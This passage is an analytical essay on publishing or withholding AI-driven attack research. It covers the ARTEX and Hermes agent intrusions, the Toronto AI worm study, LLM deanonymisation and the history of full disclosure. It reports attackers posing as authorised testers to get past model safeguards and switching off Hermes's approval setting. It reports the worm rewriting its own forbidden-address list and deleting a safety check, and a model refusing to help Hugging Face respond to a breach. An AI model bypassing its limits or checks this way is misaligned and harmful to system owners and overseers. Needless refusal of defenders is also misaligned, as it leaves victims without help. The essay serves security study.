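Happe and colleagues give two reasons why the comparison is imperfect. First, setting up a biological laboratory is expensive, which keeps out many would-be abusers, whereas an off-the-shelf model costs little to start using and almost nothing to spread. Second, attackers have more resources than defenders, so a small improvement with no scientific novelty can be alarming if it makes attacks cheaper. A board that looked only for new and dangerous knowledge would approve an agent that made existing attacks cheaper.

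The low cost of attack agents makes review more valuable, because an attacker who has the code faces few other obstacles. But it also means people can write them at home, without an employer or a review board, so review reaches fewer of the people who build them. Attack agents also differ from pathogens in a way that favours release. A company can run an agent against its own network and fix the weaknesses it finds, but a hospital can't protect its patients by releasing a pathogen on its wards.

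Governments have already tried to control attack software by law. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their list of controlled items. Researchers and major vendors objected that the rule obstructed routine work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. The United States declined to implement it as written, and the members later narrowed it. Happe and colleagues conclude that any successor to the rule needs explicit exemptions for research and a narrow definition of what it covers.

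### ARTEX and other released agents

ARTEX is the clearest case of a released agent reaching attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that a developer calling themselves "Autumn-27" put it on GitHub in July 2026. It has a web console and coordinates several agents, but it has no model of its own, so the user connects one. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state-linked groups had been using it since at least August. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

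iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists several of the attacks. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which the suspects had mostly used ARTEX and had stolen about 8.2 million records. The security company CrowdStrike found that a Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda, had used it against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. Microsoft blamed another China-aligned group for an attack in October on customers of the software company ConnectWise. Some coverage credited that group with access to more than 2,250 customer environments, but the FBI's wording, which Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) quotes, is "attempted authentication". The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 as compromised.

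The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, denied any part in the attacks and said the tool was only for authorised testing. By then other people had copied and modified it, and somebody was selling a commercial edition. In early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. Some may not have belonged to criminals, but the removal had done little to stop people using ARTEX.

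ARTEX was also hard to control in practice because its users could swap the model it ran on. The FBI found that attackers mostly connected it to DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, partly because these had no observable safeguards against requests presented as penetration testing. ARTEX's developer could not have prevented this by warning Anthropic or OpenAI.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a wider pattern in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. Besides ARTEX, attackers were using CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). These are also open-source penetration-testing frameworks, though it is unclear from that description whether any began as academic research. Google's analysts observed that such tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make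 them easier to catch. This reduces the threat, but an easily detected attack can still succeed if it finishes before anyone responds.

Google found a multi-agent system called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. Researchers had done the same kind of comparison by hand for BlueKeep, and Sophos's team had found it arduous. Google said exploit_agent was the first case it had seen of attackers automating both the discovery and exploitation of flaws without a person involved. The operator probably wrote the system, since a note in its configuration described the project as a pilot, but Google's evidence doesn't prove who wrote it.

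### Attacks in Thailand and on a database server

Happe and colleagues cite two further attacks from July 2026 as evidence of misuse. Neither shows an attacker using a purpose-built agent that someone else had published.

In the first, an intruder used an agent called Hermes inside the network of Thailand's Ministry of Finance. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko, 2026) describes logs the intruder had left on an open server. The agent had scanned ministry machines for ways to gain higher privileges and had listed a directory that included personnel records going back to 2012. Hunt.io and Diachenko found no evidence that the files had left the network, and could not establish how the intruder first got in.

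The evidence supports a smaller role for the AI agent in the Thai Finance Ministry attack than some accounts give it. Hunt.io and Diachenko call the attack "largely driven" by the agent, and Happe and colleagues write that a harness was used to hack the ministry "autonomously". But The Hacker News' *Hacker Runs Hermes AI Agent Unattended for Post-Exploitation at Thai Finance Ministry* (2026) points out that the intruder was inside before the agent started, and had written the scripts aimed at particular ministry systems. The agent did the repetitive work of scanning and reading the results. Hermes is also a general assistant, made by the AI company Nous Research, that people use to manage email and run errands. The intruder had only switched off the setting that makes it ask before running risky commands.

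The other attack is JadePuffer, which the security company Sysdig considers the first ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER* that the agent entered through a flaw in an AI development tool and moved to a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. When one login failed, the agent diagnosed the problem and sent a working fix 31 seconds later, which Clark considers too fast for a person.

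JadePuffer also shows how unpredictable behaviour can hurt a victim. The agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. A competent extortionist would avoid this, since victims have little reason to pay if paying never restores their data.

Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions or configuration, so nobody outside the operation knows whether the attacker downloaded, bought or built the agent. Sysdig also doesn't know where the agent got the database password, which a person may have supplied. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* adds that nobody had independently confirmed Sysdig's account and that the company sells products for detecting such attacks.

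None of these accounts traces an attacker's tool to a published research paper. The released agents whose origin is known came from an independent developer and a company. Attackers may turn to academic agents next, but a prototype that only its author can keep running is less attractive to them than ARTEX, which has a console and accepts objectives in plain language. Similarly, the early BlueKeep exploits were not yet weapons because other people could not easily use them. A researcher worried about misuse might therefore do more good by leaving out a convenient interface than by avoiding the word "agent".

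### Where an attack agent begins

The main objection to drawing a line at purpose-built agents is that the line is vague, as Hermes illustrates. A coding agent has the same parts as an attack agent and many of the same tools, because programmers also need to run commands and read files. Carlini found serious flaws in Linux using only Claude Code and a short script.

Attackers easily cross the supposed line between general-purpose agents and attack agents. In July 2026 a group with suspected links to China attacked Taiwanese government systems for four days, using up to eight agents at once. The group built its system from Hermes and OpenClaw, two free agent frameworks that were not made for hacking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI ...* (2026). The Israeli security firm Dream, which discovered the operation, reported that it compromised at least 85 accounts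 and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan confirmed the campaign on 13 August, according to SC Media's *The Taiwan attack was built with two free downloads*. CyberInsider, citing Google's previous threat tracker, describes another intrusion in which the attacker combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prepared instructions. It is hard to say whether those instructions amounted to an attack agent or just a long prompt.

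The objection also applies to the argument about behaviour, impact and users. Hermes behaves unpredictably, can affect systems its makers never considered, and is open to anyone. If these properties make an attack agent different in kind, they make every capable general agent so too, and the argument is also a reason not to release any of them. Happe and colleagues could answer that general agents have a great many harmless uses, while an attack agent's only honest users are people who test security. That is a reasonable basis for treating the two differently, but it depends on weighing benefits against harms, which makes the difference one of degree.

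Some agents are clearly built for attack, even if the boundary of the category is vague. ARTEX includes a command-and control platform, which is software for directing operations on other people's machines and has no use in ordinary work such as building a website. Reviewers could look for components that serve only an attack, such as tools for managing compromised computers or evading detection, and ignore ordinary planning and memory. This would identify purpose-built attack agents, but it wouldn't show that the distinction matters much. If a free general agent does nearly as well as a purpose-built one, then *r*, the effort saved on each target, is small, because an attacker without the publication would have used the general agent rather than working by hand. Researchers can measure the difference by giving both agents the same model and test systems. If the purpose-built agent does much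 better, its authors have good reason to withhold whatever accounts for the improvement.

### Honest users and self-sufficient attackers

Penetration testers object that they need these tools. Adam Marre, chief information security officer at the security firm Arctic Wolf, told KSL's *Expert* that ARTEX was meant to let defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Happe and colleagues accept much of this. Many organisations can't afford a human tester, and a cheap agent could give them at least some protection.

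This establishes that defenders need access, but not that everyone must be able to download the code. Companies such as Amazon already sell penetration testing by AI agents as a service, and a provider can check that a customer owns the systems under test. But a provider can also refuse legitimate defenders. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Happe and colleagues report that Hugging Face's preferred model, Anthropic's Opus, refused to help with the investigation because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the company used an open-weight model instead. Restricted access would need a quick exception for defenders in the middle of an attack. Such an exception is hard to design because attackers also claim to be authorised testers, as those behind the Taiwan campaign did to get past their model's safeguards.

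Some attackers build their own agents. The Taiwan campaign is one example, exploit_agent is probably another, and Google found that another group linked to China was developing an automated attack framework. Withholding a research agent would do little to slow these groups. Yet ARTEX, a free tool from a pseudonymous developer, attracted capable attackers as well as beginners. Vapor Panda and the group behind the ConnectWise attack both used it, perhaps because it saved them work or because a tool that many groups share makes an attack harder to trace. It saves much more work for people who could not have built an agent themselves. The FBI judged that ARTEX let people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once.

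## The case for building strong attacks and withholding the means

The arguments about low-effort demonstrations and attack agents are both reasons to keep published attacks weak. Another view is that building an attack and publishing it are separate decisions. On this view, researchers should make an attack as strong as a capable adversary could, because otherwise they can't know how much danger people are in. They should then publish the measurements and withhold the tool.

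The reason for going to this trouble is that a weak attack can give false reassurance. Suppose researchers attack a system and succeed in a fraction *s* of their attempts. Defenders care about a different number, *S*, the success rate of the best attack that a real adversary could afford. The adversary could have chosen the researchers' attack, so

*s* ≤ *S*

A high *s* means the system is vulnerable, however little work went into the attack, but a low *s* means either that the system is secure or that the attack was poorly made, and readers can't tell which. Researchers can settle this only by improving the attack until further work no longer raises *s*. The argument therefore matters most for attacks that fail or barely succeed in their simplest form.

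### The University of Toronto worm

In June 2026 a team led by Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, applied this reasoning to the assumption that small open-weight models are too weak to threaten networks or copy themselves. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that earlier evaluations had dismissed the models on these grounds. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, people often play down the risk for the same reason. Much of AI policy depends on the assumption being right, because AI companies can't police models that attackers run privately.

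In an interview in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, Papernot said that academics learn about incidents only when AI developers choose to release information. They therefore have to study a threat themselves before they can work on countermeasures. He wants governments to make incident reports mandatory.

Guan and colleagues built their worm around an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), though an expensive data-centre one. They report that such a model "fails rapidly" when given only an instruction and a set of tools, because it loses track of its goal and attempts steps out of order. A low-effort demonstration would therefore have supported the assumption. The team instead wrote a scaffold that divides the attack into stages and gives the model only the information it needs at each one.

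They tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for a company's Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They planted at least one known flaw or configuration mistake in each machine. In each of 15 runs, they started one copy of the worm and left it alone for seven days. The table shows its attempts, totalled over all the runs.

| Stage | Attempts that got this far | Share of the previous stage |
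|---|---|---|
| Attacked a machine | 954 | |
| Correctly identified its weakness | 785 | 82% |
| Gained administrator control | 346 | 44% |
| Started a working copy there | 306 | 88% |

Only about a third of attempts ended with a new copy of the worm. Most failures came at the exploitation stage, usually because the model chose a suitable attack but wrote faulty code for it. Other copies could retry a machine that had resisted the first, which made up for these failures. In an average run, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. It took about five days to reach half the network, far longer than a traditional worm that replays a fixed exploit.

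Two of the percentages that Guan and colleagues report are too high, though neither error changes the main finding. They describe the 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, which much of the press coverage repeated as nearly three-quarters, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. They probably divided by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm identified in a run, which does give 73.8%. They also give a 44% success rate for "all attempts", but this leaves out those in which the worm had misidentified the weakness. With these included, the worm gained control in 36% of attempts.

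Three of the planted flaws had become public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm looked up published information about them and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three, that information included instructions for exploiting the flaw, so the worm was adapting other people's exploits more than inventing its own. Still, such a worm can use new exploits as they are published, without updates from its author.

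There is less evidence that the worm can run on stolen computing power. In the main runs, every copy used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers supplied. In a separate test, the worm installed its own model on a captured machine in about 69% of 32 attempts.

### What the Toronto team left out

Guan and colleagues left out anything that would help the worm hide, such as disguising its code, encrypting its messages or deleting its traces, because they could show that it was able to spread without these. It left obvious signs that a network monitor could look for. They also chose not to let it use stolen accounts with commercial AI companies. Such accounts might have made the worm more capable, but they would have complicated a test of open-weight models.

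The researchers then removed the scaffold's code, most of its tools and some of its reasoning steps from the paper, leaving an outline in the public version. That version also omits the model's name (Help Net Security, *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks*, 2026). For each detail, the researchers weighed how much it would help an attacker against how much other scientists needed it to understand the threat.

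Because there was no single vendor to warn, the team consulted several university offices and notified a number of Canadian government bodies, which the university describes as national science, security and defence organisations. The researchers plan to release the test network and document their containment methods after the paper passes peer review. The university is also setting up a process for vetted researchers to request access to the worm itself under a usage agreement. This process did not exist when the paper came out, so outsiders at first had to judge the worm by its description.

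Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, an AI security nonprofit, called the worm result "bigger than Mythos" because even small, freely available models were now good enough to drive a worm, according to Goldman (2026) in *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, told Goldman that the work was an important warning, but that real companies have monitoring and authentication that could change the outcome. He added that such a worm has to move large model files around a network, which defenders could notice. Dan Lahav, head of the AI security company Irregular, told The Star that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" and that their odd behaviour can set off defences (*Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI*, 2026).

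The paper supports these doubts. Every machine on the test network was vulnerable and reachable from every other, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The inequality *s* ≤ *S* assumes that researchers and adversaries face the same target. A strong attack on an undefended network may succeed more often than any adversary would against a real company, causing false alarm instead of false reassurance. The lack of concealment has the opposite effect, but nobody knows how large that effect is. The study is therefore good evidence that a small open-weight model can drive a worm, which is the assumption it was designed to test, but weak evidence of how far such a worm would spread through a defended network.

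### Measuring deanonymisation at scale

The earlier study that matched anonymised interviews to published research used an off-the-shelf model and web search, and identified six projects. It showed that the attack was possible, but six matches can't show how many people are at risk. A second team took up that question in February 2026.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) began with a similarly simple attack. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a summary of each account and asked it to find the person on the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the others. The attack cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

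The researchers give three reasons for not stopping there. They couldn't tell how much of the success came from the model and how much from the search engine. They had few people with known identities to test on. And the agent produced only a single success rate, while they wanted to know how the results would change if an attacker were more or less cautious about naming someone. Caution affects both *recall*, the share of identifiable people whom the attacker names correctly, and *precision*, the share of the attacker's answers that are correct. An attacker who answers only when very sure will have high precision but usually lower recall.

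Precision is hard to maintain across a whole platform because many accounts will have no match in the attacker's records. Lermen and colleagues give a formula, which in simpler notation is

precision = *πt* / (*πt* + *πw* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the share of accounts that have a match, *t* is the share of those that the attacker matches correctly, *w* is the share of those matched to the wrong person, and *f* is the share of accounts *without* a match to which the attacker nevertheless gives a name. Take invented values of 50% for *t*, 2% for *w* and 1% for *f*. If every account has a match, precision is 96%. If only one account in a hundred has a match, precision falls to 33%, and two out of three people named are the wrong ones. A quick demonstration on people who are all known to have a match can't measure *f* at all.

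The team therefore built a pipeline in which language models summarise each person's posts, a search finds the most similar profiles, and stronger models compare the candidates and estimate how confident they are in a match. They tested it on three datasets with known matches. The first linked LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. For the other two, they split Reddit users' histories in half, by film forum in one and by date in the other, and treated each half as a separate account. The table gives recall with each method tuned so that 99% of its answers were correct. The older method adapts the well-known attack on Netflix film ratings.

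| Accounts to match | Candidates | Pipeline | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile and Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film comments in different forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit comments from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

If the researchers had tested only the search stage, their results would have been falsely reassuring. On the first dataset, that stage alone identified 4.4% of people at 99% precision, a tenth of what the full pipeline achieved. The risk also varied widely among users in the film data. At 90% precision, the pipeline found 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves of their history, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

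The numbers may still be too high for people who take care to stay anonymous. Anyone who links a forum account to LinkedIn probably wasn't hiding, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Extrapolating from 10,000 candidates to a million, they expect about 35% recall at 90% precision, but warn readers to allow a large margin of error.

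In their ethics statement, they argue that "any moderately sophisticated actor" can already do what they did, so publication adds little risk. They withheld the pipeline's code, the processed data, and the web-search agent's prompts and configuration. Yet in their open science statement, they argue that releasing the code would make it "trivial" for someone to attack anonymous accounts. The two claims are consistent only if they refer to different attackers. A skilled programmer could rebuild the pipeline from the paper, which describes its stages and names the commercial models used, while someone who can't program would gain a great deal from finished code. Withholding these materials therefore protects people from unskilled attackers, such as a vindictive acquaintance, much better than from a government or a company.

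### Withholding a prompt or a model

An earlier case involved much less engineering. In 2024 Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign tested whether agents could exploit 15 known software flaws. Their agent had only 91 lines of code and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. It exploited 87% of the flaws when given their public descriptions and 7% without them. GPT-3.5, eight open-weight models and two conventional scanning tools exploited none. The researchers told OpenAI about their findings before publication, and the company asked them not to release their prompts. They left the prompts out of the paper for ethical reasons and offered them on request.

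The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much a result can depend on the test. Anyone who tested GPT-4 without the descriptions, or used only open-weight models, would have concluded that agents posed little threat to systems with known flaws. The higher figure was the relevant one because the descriptions are public and attackers can read them.

Anthropic went much further in April 2026 and withheld a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, saying it was too powerful for public release because hackers could use it to exploit flaws faster than ever before. According to The Star, Anthropic gave access to about 40 organisations that maintain critical infrastructure so they could repair their systems first, and announced in June that it would add 150 more. OpenAI restricted a similar system a week after Anthropic's April announcement but soon expanded access to thousands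 of partners.

Restricted access let some defenders use Mythos to find flaws. Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos had uncovered more than 10,000 flaws by June. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, had found 2,000, including 400 of high or critical severity. The Toronto worm offered defenders no comparable benefit, because withholding it kept it from them as well as from attackers. But restricting access to Mythos also meant that Anthropic had to decide which defenders to help first. David Lie, a Toronto computer scientist who reviewed the worm paper but did not work on it, told The New York Times, in the report that The Star reprinted, that wider distribution was "the way to go", so that more people could fix their vulnerabilities.

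Critics of the Mythos announcement complained that the secrecy was also good marketing. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is advertising how capable the product is, and outsiders who can't use it can't easily contradict the claim. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), an AFP report, mentions broader accusations from the White House and Silicon Valley that Anthropic and OpenAI stoke fears about AI to protect their market position. The danger can be real despite a commercial motive, and Cloudflare's results suggest that the model was useful for finding flaws. But the motive is a reason to scrutinise a company's description of what it has withheld more closely than a similar statement from researchers with nothing to sell. Academics have an interest too, since alarming results bring them attention and funding.

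### Whether others can check a redacted claim

Readers of a redacted paper have to take part of the evidence on trust, but other researchers can sometimes confirm the result by building their own version. Lermen and colleagues, for example, reached a similar conclusion to the earlier interview study without its prompts. They attacked the same transcripts with their own agent, without splitting the task into harmless-looking steps. It named 11 scientists, and they judged nine of the matches correct. They caution that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either experiment, because the interviewees have not confirmed who they are.

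The planned release of the Toronto test network would allow this kind of check, since other teams could run their own agents on the same 33 machines and see whether a small model can spread. Guan and colleagues also used separate programs to check whether each machine had been taken over, rather than relying on the worm's logs alone, because the worm could change its own code.

It is harder to check *why* a redacted attack worked. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, argued that the Illinois agent may have owed much of its success to web search, because public exploit code for many of the 15 flaws was easy to find. If so, GPT-4 had mostly found and used other people's exploits. To settle this, readers needed a record of the agent's searches, which the paper did not include.

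The worm paper has the same difficulty. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News objected that it does not show why the worm needs a language model, since a program that tried every known exploit might do as well, and remarked that the information was apparently "too dangerous to release". The published results partly answer this. Many of the planted weaknesses were configuration mistakes and similar errors for which no ready-made exploit exists, and the worm did about as well on these as on catalogued flaws. A scripted worm on the same network would be a more direct test. But Guan and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the scaffold's design limits such attacks more than the model's ability does. To test that, an outsider would need to change one and hold the other fixed, but the paper withholds both the scaffold's details and the model's name.

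Vetted access could solve this problem if universities grant it to sceptics as well as collaborators. A less demanding alternative is for a journal to have one independent team run the attack and publish a short report on whether the results hold up and what produced them. Readers would then have to trust that team instead of the author.

### How long a redaction lasts

The repeat of the interview study also shows that a redaction may give protection for only a short time. The second team got the same kind of result within a few months, although its members were experts and had no need to hide what they were doing. In 2024 the Illinois researchers' eight open-weight models could not exploit any of the flaws. Two years later, the Toronto worm was exploiting newly disclosed flaws with an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. Progress in models has probably removed most of any protection the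 Illinois team gained by withholding its prompts.

A redacted paper also still reveals that the attack works, which can itself help attackers. For example, using invented figures, a criminal group might need 2,000 hours to try to build an AI worm and believe it has a 10% chance of success. It would then expect to need 20,000 hours for each working worm, which may not seem worthwhile. If a credible paper raises the group's estimate to 80%, the expected time falls to 2,500 hours, even though the paper contains no code. The effect is smaller if attackers already believe the attack is possible. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Mike Wilkes of the security company Aikido says it is safe to presume that someone on the attackers' side has had the idea and begun work. Papernot has said much the same, but neither offers public evidence of a specific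 project.

Other researchers may publish what the first team withheld. On 12 October 2026, four months after the Toronto paper, Anthropic reported experiments with self-copying models. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* describes a test on a sealed network of eight simulated Android devices. Only one model, GLM-5.2, reliably found new devices, copied itself to them and started again, and it reached all eight in four of five trials. Anthropic named the model, although the Toronto team had chosen not to name theirs. However, Anthropic had left the devices without passwords, so its test provides little evidence about breaking into protected machines, which was the difficult part of the Toronto work.

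Anthropic expects smaller models to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026. If that is right, knowing the identity of one capable model will soon be of little use to an attacker, while the scaffold that let a weak model break into dozens of different machines may stay useful for longer. Researchers who can't keep everything secret would do better to protect the parts that took them the most work. Even a redaction that lasts only a year can be worthwhile if defenders use that time. The worm relied on known flaws and careless configuration, which companies have been slow to fix for decades.

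### Prototypes that get out

Building a strong attack creates a risk even if its authors publish nothing, because the attack can escape or somebody can steal it. The Toronto team had reason to worry about escape. Its worm included a list of network addresses it was not allowed to attack, and at least once it found the list in its own code and rewrote it without being told to. In another case, a safety check stopped new copies from starting on certain machines, so the worm removed the check and tried again.

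Guan and colleagues treated the worm's behaviour in these cases as a response to failed attempts, and there is no need to suppose that it was trying to get free. Either way, an agent that can edit its own code can also remove any limits written into it. The researchers had placed their real barriers outside the virtual machines, in the software that runs them, where the worm could not reach. These barriers blocked traffic to the outside world and supplied a stored copy of the software that the worm would otherwise have downloaded from the internet. The team reports that nothing got out, and recommends that experts review containment separately from the science and that every laboratory have a way to shut its experiment down.

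An attack can also leave the laboratory through an ordinary mistake by the researchers who built it. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used gpt-oss-20b to write scripts for searching, copying and encrypting a victim's files. ESET found it on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs and shares them with security companies.

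PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University's engineering school. The researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, and nothing in the files indicated that they came from a university. According to the university, ESET at first believed that criminals were developing the program. ESET's original announcement presented it as newly discovered malware, but also said that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work and that nobody had seen it in a real attack. Many people who repeated the news left out this qualification. After the researchers came forward, ESET updated its account but maintained that PromptLock was still the first known example of its kind.

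The university said the prototype did not work outside its laboratory setting, and no victims were identified. But the episode took up ESET's analysts' time and misled the public about what criminals were doing. It also gave the program to people the researchers had not chosen, before they had published their paper, so they lost some control over what to withhold. The researchers could have avoided the confusion by labelling the files as research or by testing them with antivirus software on their own machines.

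## The case for publishing working attacks in full

A researcher who withholds an attack decides who may have it, and supporters of full disclosure don't trust researchers, vendors or governments to make that choice well. They argue that system owners ignore private reports, that defenders can't test their systems without working code, and that capable attackers write their own exploits whether or not anyone publishes one.

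### From Bugtraq to Metasploit

In the early 1990s, people who found software flaws were supposed to report them privately to the vendor or to CERT, the forerunner of CERT/CC. Many of them complained that nothing happened afterwards. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people discussed flaws openly, including how to exploit them.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier defended full publication in a 2007 essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. By his account, vendors at first ignored private reports and sometimes threatened the people who sent them. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and vendors dismissed the flaws as theoretical. Vendors started fixing flaws only when researchers published everything. Schneier thought secrecy could work only if attackers couldn't find flaws for themselves and companies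 would spend money fixing flaws the public didn't know about, and he believed neither was true.

Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, had made the opposing case in October 2001 in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. He argued that published exploit details had helped the people who wrote Code Red, Nimda and other worms that spread across the internet that year. Administrators, he wrote, don't need to know how to exploit a flaw to protect against it. Patches already existed for the flaws the worms used, so publication had failed to frighten people into patching.

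Both could be right, since Schneier was writing mostly about vendors and Culp mostly about their customers. Publication may force a company to write a patch but do little to make people install it. Microsoft patched BlueKeep without being forced, but many users were slow to install the patch.

H. D. Moore released Metasploit in 2003. Before that, exploits of varying quality had circulated on mailing lists, each with its own instructions. Metasploit put them into a common format, so that a tester could choose one, enter a target and run it. This made published exploits much more useful to both defenders and criminals.

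### Slow vendors and overloaded ones

Some vendors still leave reports unanswered. In 2021 a researcher known as IllusionofChaos published three flaws in Apple's iOS 15, with exploit code, after waiting up to half a year for fixes and then giving Apple ten days to explain the delay. TechRadar's *Another disgruntled analyst discloses zero-day iOS 15 bugs* reports that Apple did not respond, and that an anonymous developer claimed to have fixed all three barely a day after publication. If the claim is true, the flaws were not especially hard to repair, though a fix from Apple would have needed more testing.

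Researchers can apply this kind of pressure without publishing working code. In 2011 TippingPoint, which ran a bug bounty programme (paying people to report flaws), published one-paragraph descriptions of 22 unpatched flaws after its 180-day limit had passed. Ullrich, in *Tippingpoint Releases Details on Unpatched Bugs*, judged that the descriptions usually gave too little detail to build an exploit, though they might help someone rediscover the flaw. A supporter of full disclosure could reply that vendors take such notices seriously only because they know a full exploit may follow.

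Other owners are slow because they receive too many reports. Happe and colleagues give the example of cURL, a data-transfer tool that billions of devices use. Language models made it easy to write plausible but false bug reports, and the share of valid ones fell from a long-term rate of 15% to 5% in 2025. The project stopped paying for reports in early 2026. The reports have since improved so much that the maintainers spend hours a day on good ones. Publishing an exploit may move one flaw to the front of the queue, but it doesn't give the maintainers more time, and if many researchers do it at once, the maintainers are no better off.

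### Working code as a test

Running an exploit can settle a question that a written report leaves open. In 2019 a researcher at GitHub Security Lab reported a flaw in libssh2, a library that programs use to connect securely to remote computers. The maintainers fixed their development version within days and believed that their latest release, 1.8.2, was unaffected. More than a month later, the researcher ran the proof of concept against 1.8.2 and it worked. The maintainers then had to issue another release, almost three months after the report. Without the code, the misunderstanding could have lasted much longer.

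Security companies also use exploits to build their defences. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how a team at VulnCheck writes exploits, runs them on test targets, creates detections from them and then tries to get past the detections.

Neither example depends on publication, since the GitHub researcher had sent the code to the maintainers privately and VulnCheck's team can write its own. Publication matters most to defenders who can run and adapt an exploit but can't write one, and whom no researcher would think to contact. Running public exploits is also risky for these defenders, because some contain malware meant for the analysts who run them.

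A recent case supports the claim that capable attackers don't wait for publication. In October 2026, details of PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the web programming language PHP, leaked before the agreed publication date, and PHP's maintainers had to rush out their patch. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the disclosure, and that it is unclear how the attacker knew. For those four days, secrecy kept the details from ordinary defenders while at least one attacker had them. But most of the attempts came after disclosure. Jamieson O'Reilly, the offensive security specialist who also commented on the Toronto worm, told Information Age (*Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*) that they soon rose from thousands into the millions.

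Calif, the research firm whose PHP details leaked, also had details of a Java flaw leak in November. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Calif announced that it was going public early, Oracle and OpenJDK released fixes that afternoon, and Calif then published a technical account. Even after two leaks in two months, it withheld its exploits for specific applications, pointing out that each target needs its own setup.

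### The argument restated for AI

Douglas McKee updated the argument in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. He begins with React2Shell, a flaw in software for building websites. In December 2025 attackers used a public proof of concept for it to target more than 50 organisations within hours. McKee accepts that publication makes attacks more likely, because unskilled attackers run public code they don't understand. But he thinks the danger is greater when skilled attackers have an exploit that defenders have never seen, because security teams can't test their detections or learn how the flaw behaves. He thinks AI strengthens the case for publication, since a security vendor can give a published exploit to a model and get detection rules within seconds.

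McKee offers no measurements. Once a rule is written, somebody still has to check that it catches real attacks, and organisations have to install it. AI may save attackers and defenders equal time in studying the exploit, but defenders still have the slow job of patching thousands of machines, while an attacker needs to find only one that is unpatched. McKee's opening example describes organisations breached before they could patch.

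McKee is director of vulnerability intelligence at Rapid7, which owns Metasploit and so has an interest in the free circulation of exploits. His column doesn't mention this interest, though that doesn't refute his argument. His conclusion is also milder than the column's title. He warns that reckless disclosure can do real harm and asks the industry to find a middle ground.

### Attack agents as open-source testing tools

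The same reasoning can apply to attack agents, which could give some protection to organisations that can't afford a penetration tester. Happe and colleagues cite an estimated global shortage of 4.7 million security workers, so hiring won't solve the problem soon. But they give no figures for how many small organisations use these agents. An organisation with nobody to interpret the findings and make the repairs would gain little.

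Open release also makes research easier to check. When a scaffold is public, other teams can repeat comparisons such as Happe and Cito's test of cochise with newer models, and can test later models under the same conditions. Outsiders couldn't do this with the Toronto worm while its authors withheld the scaffold. This is a strong reason to give researchers the code, but it doesn't show that everyone else needs it.

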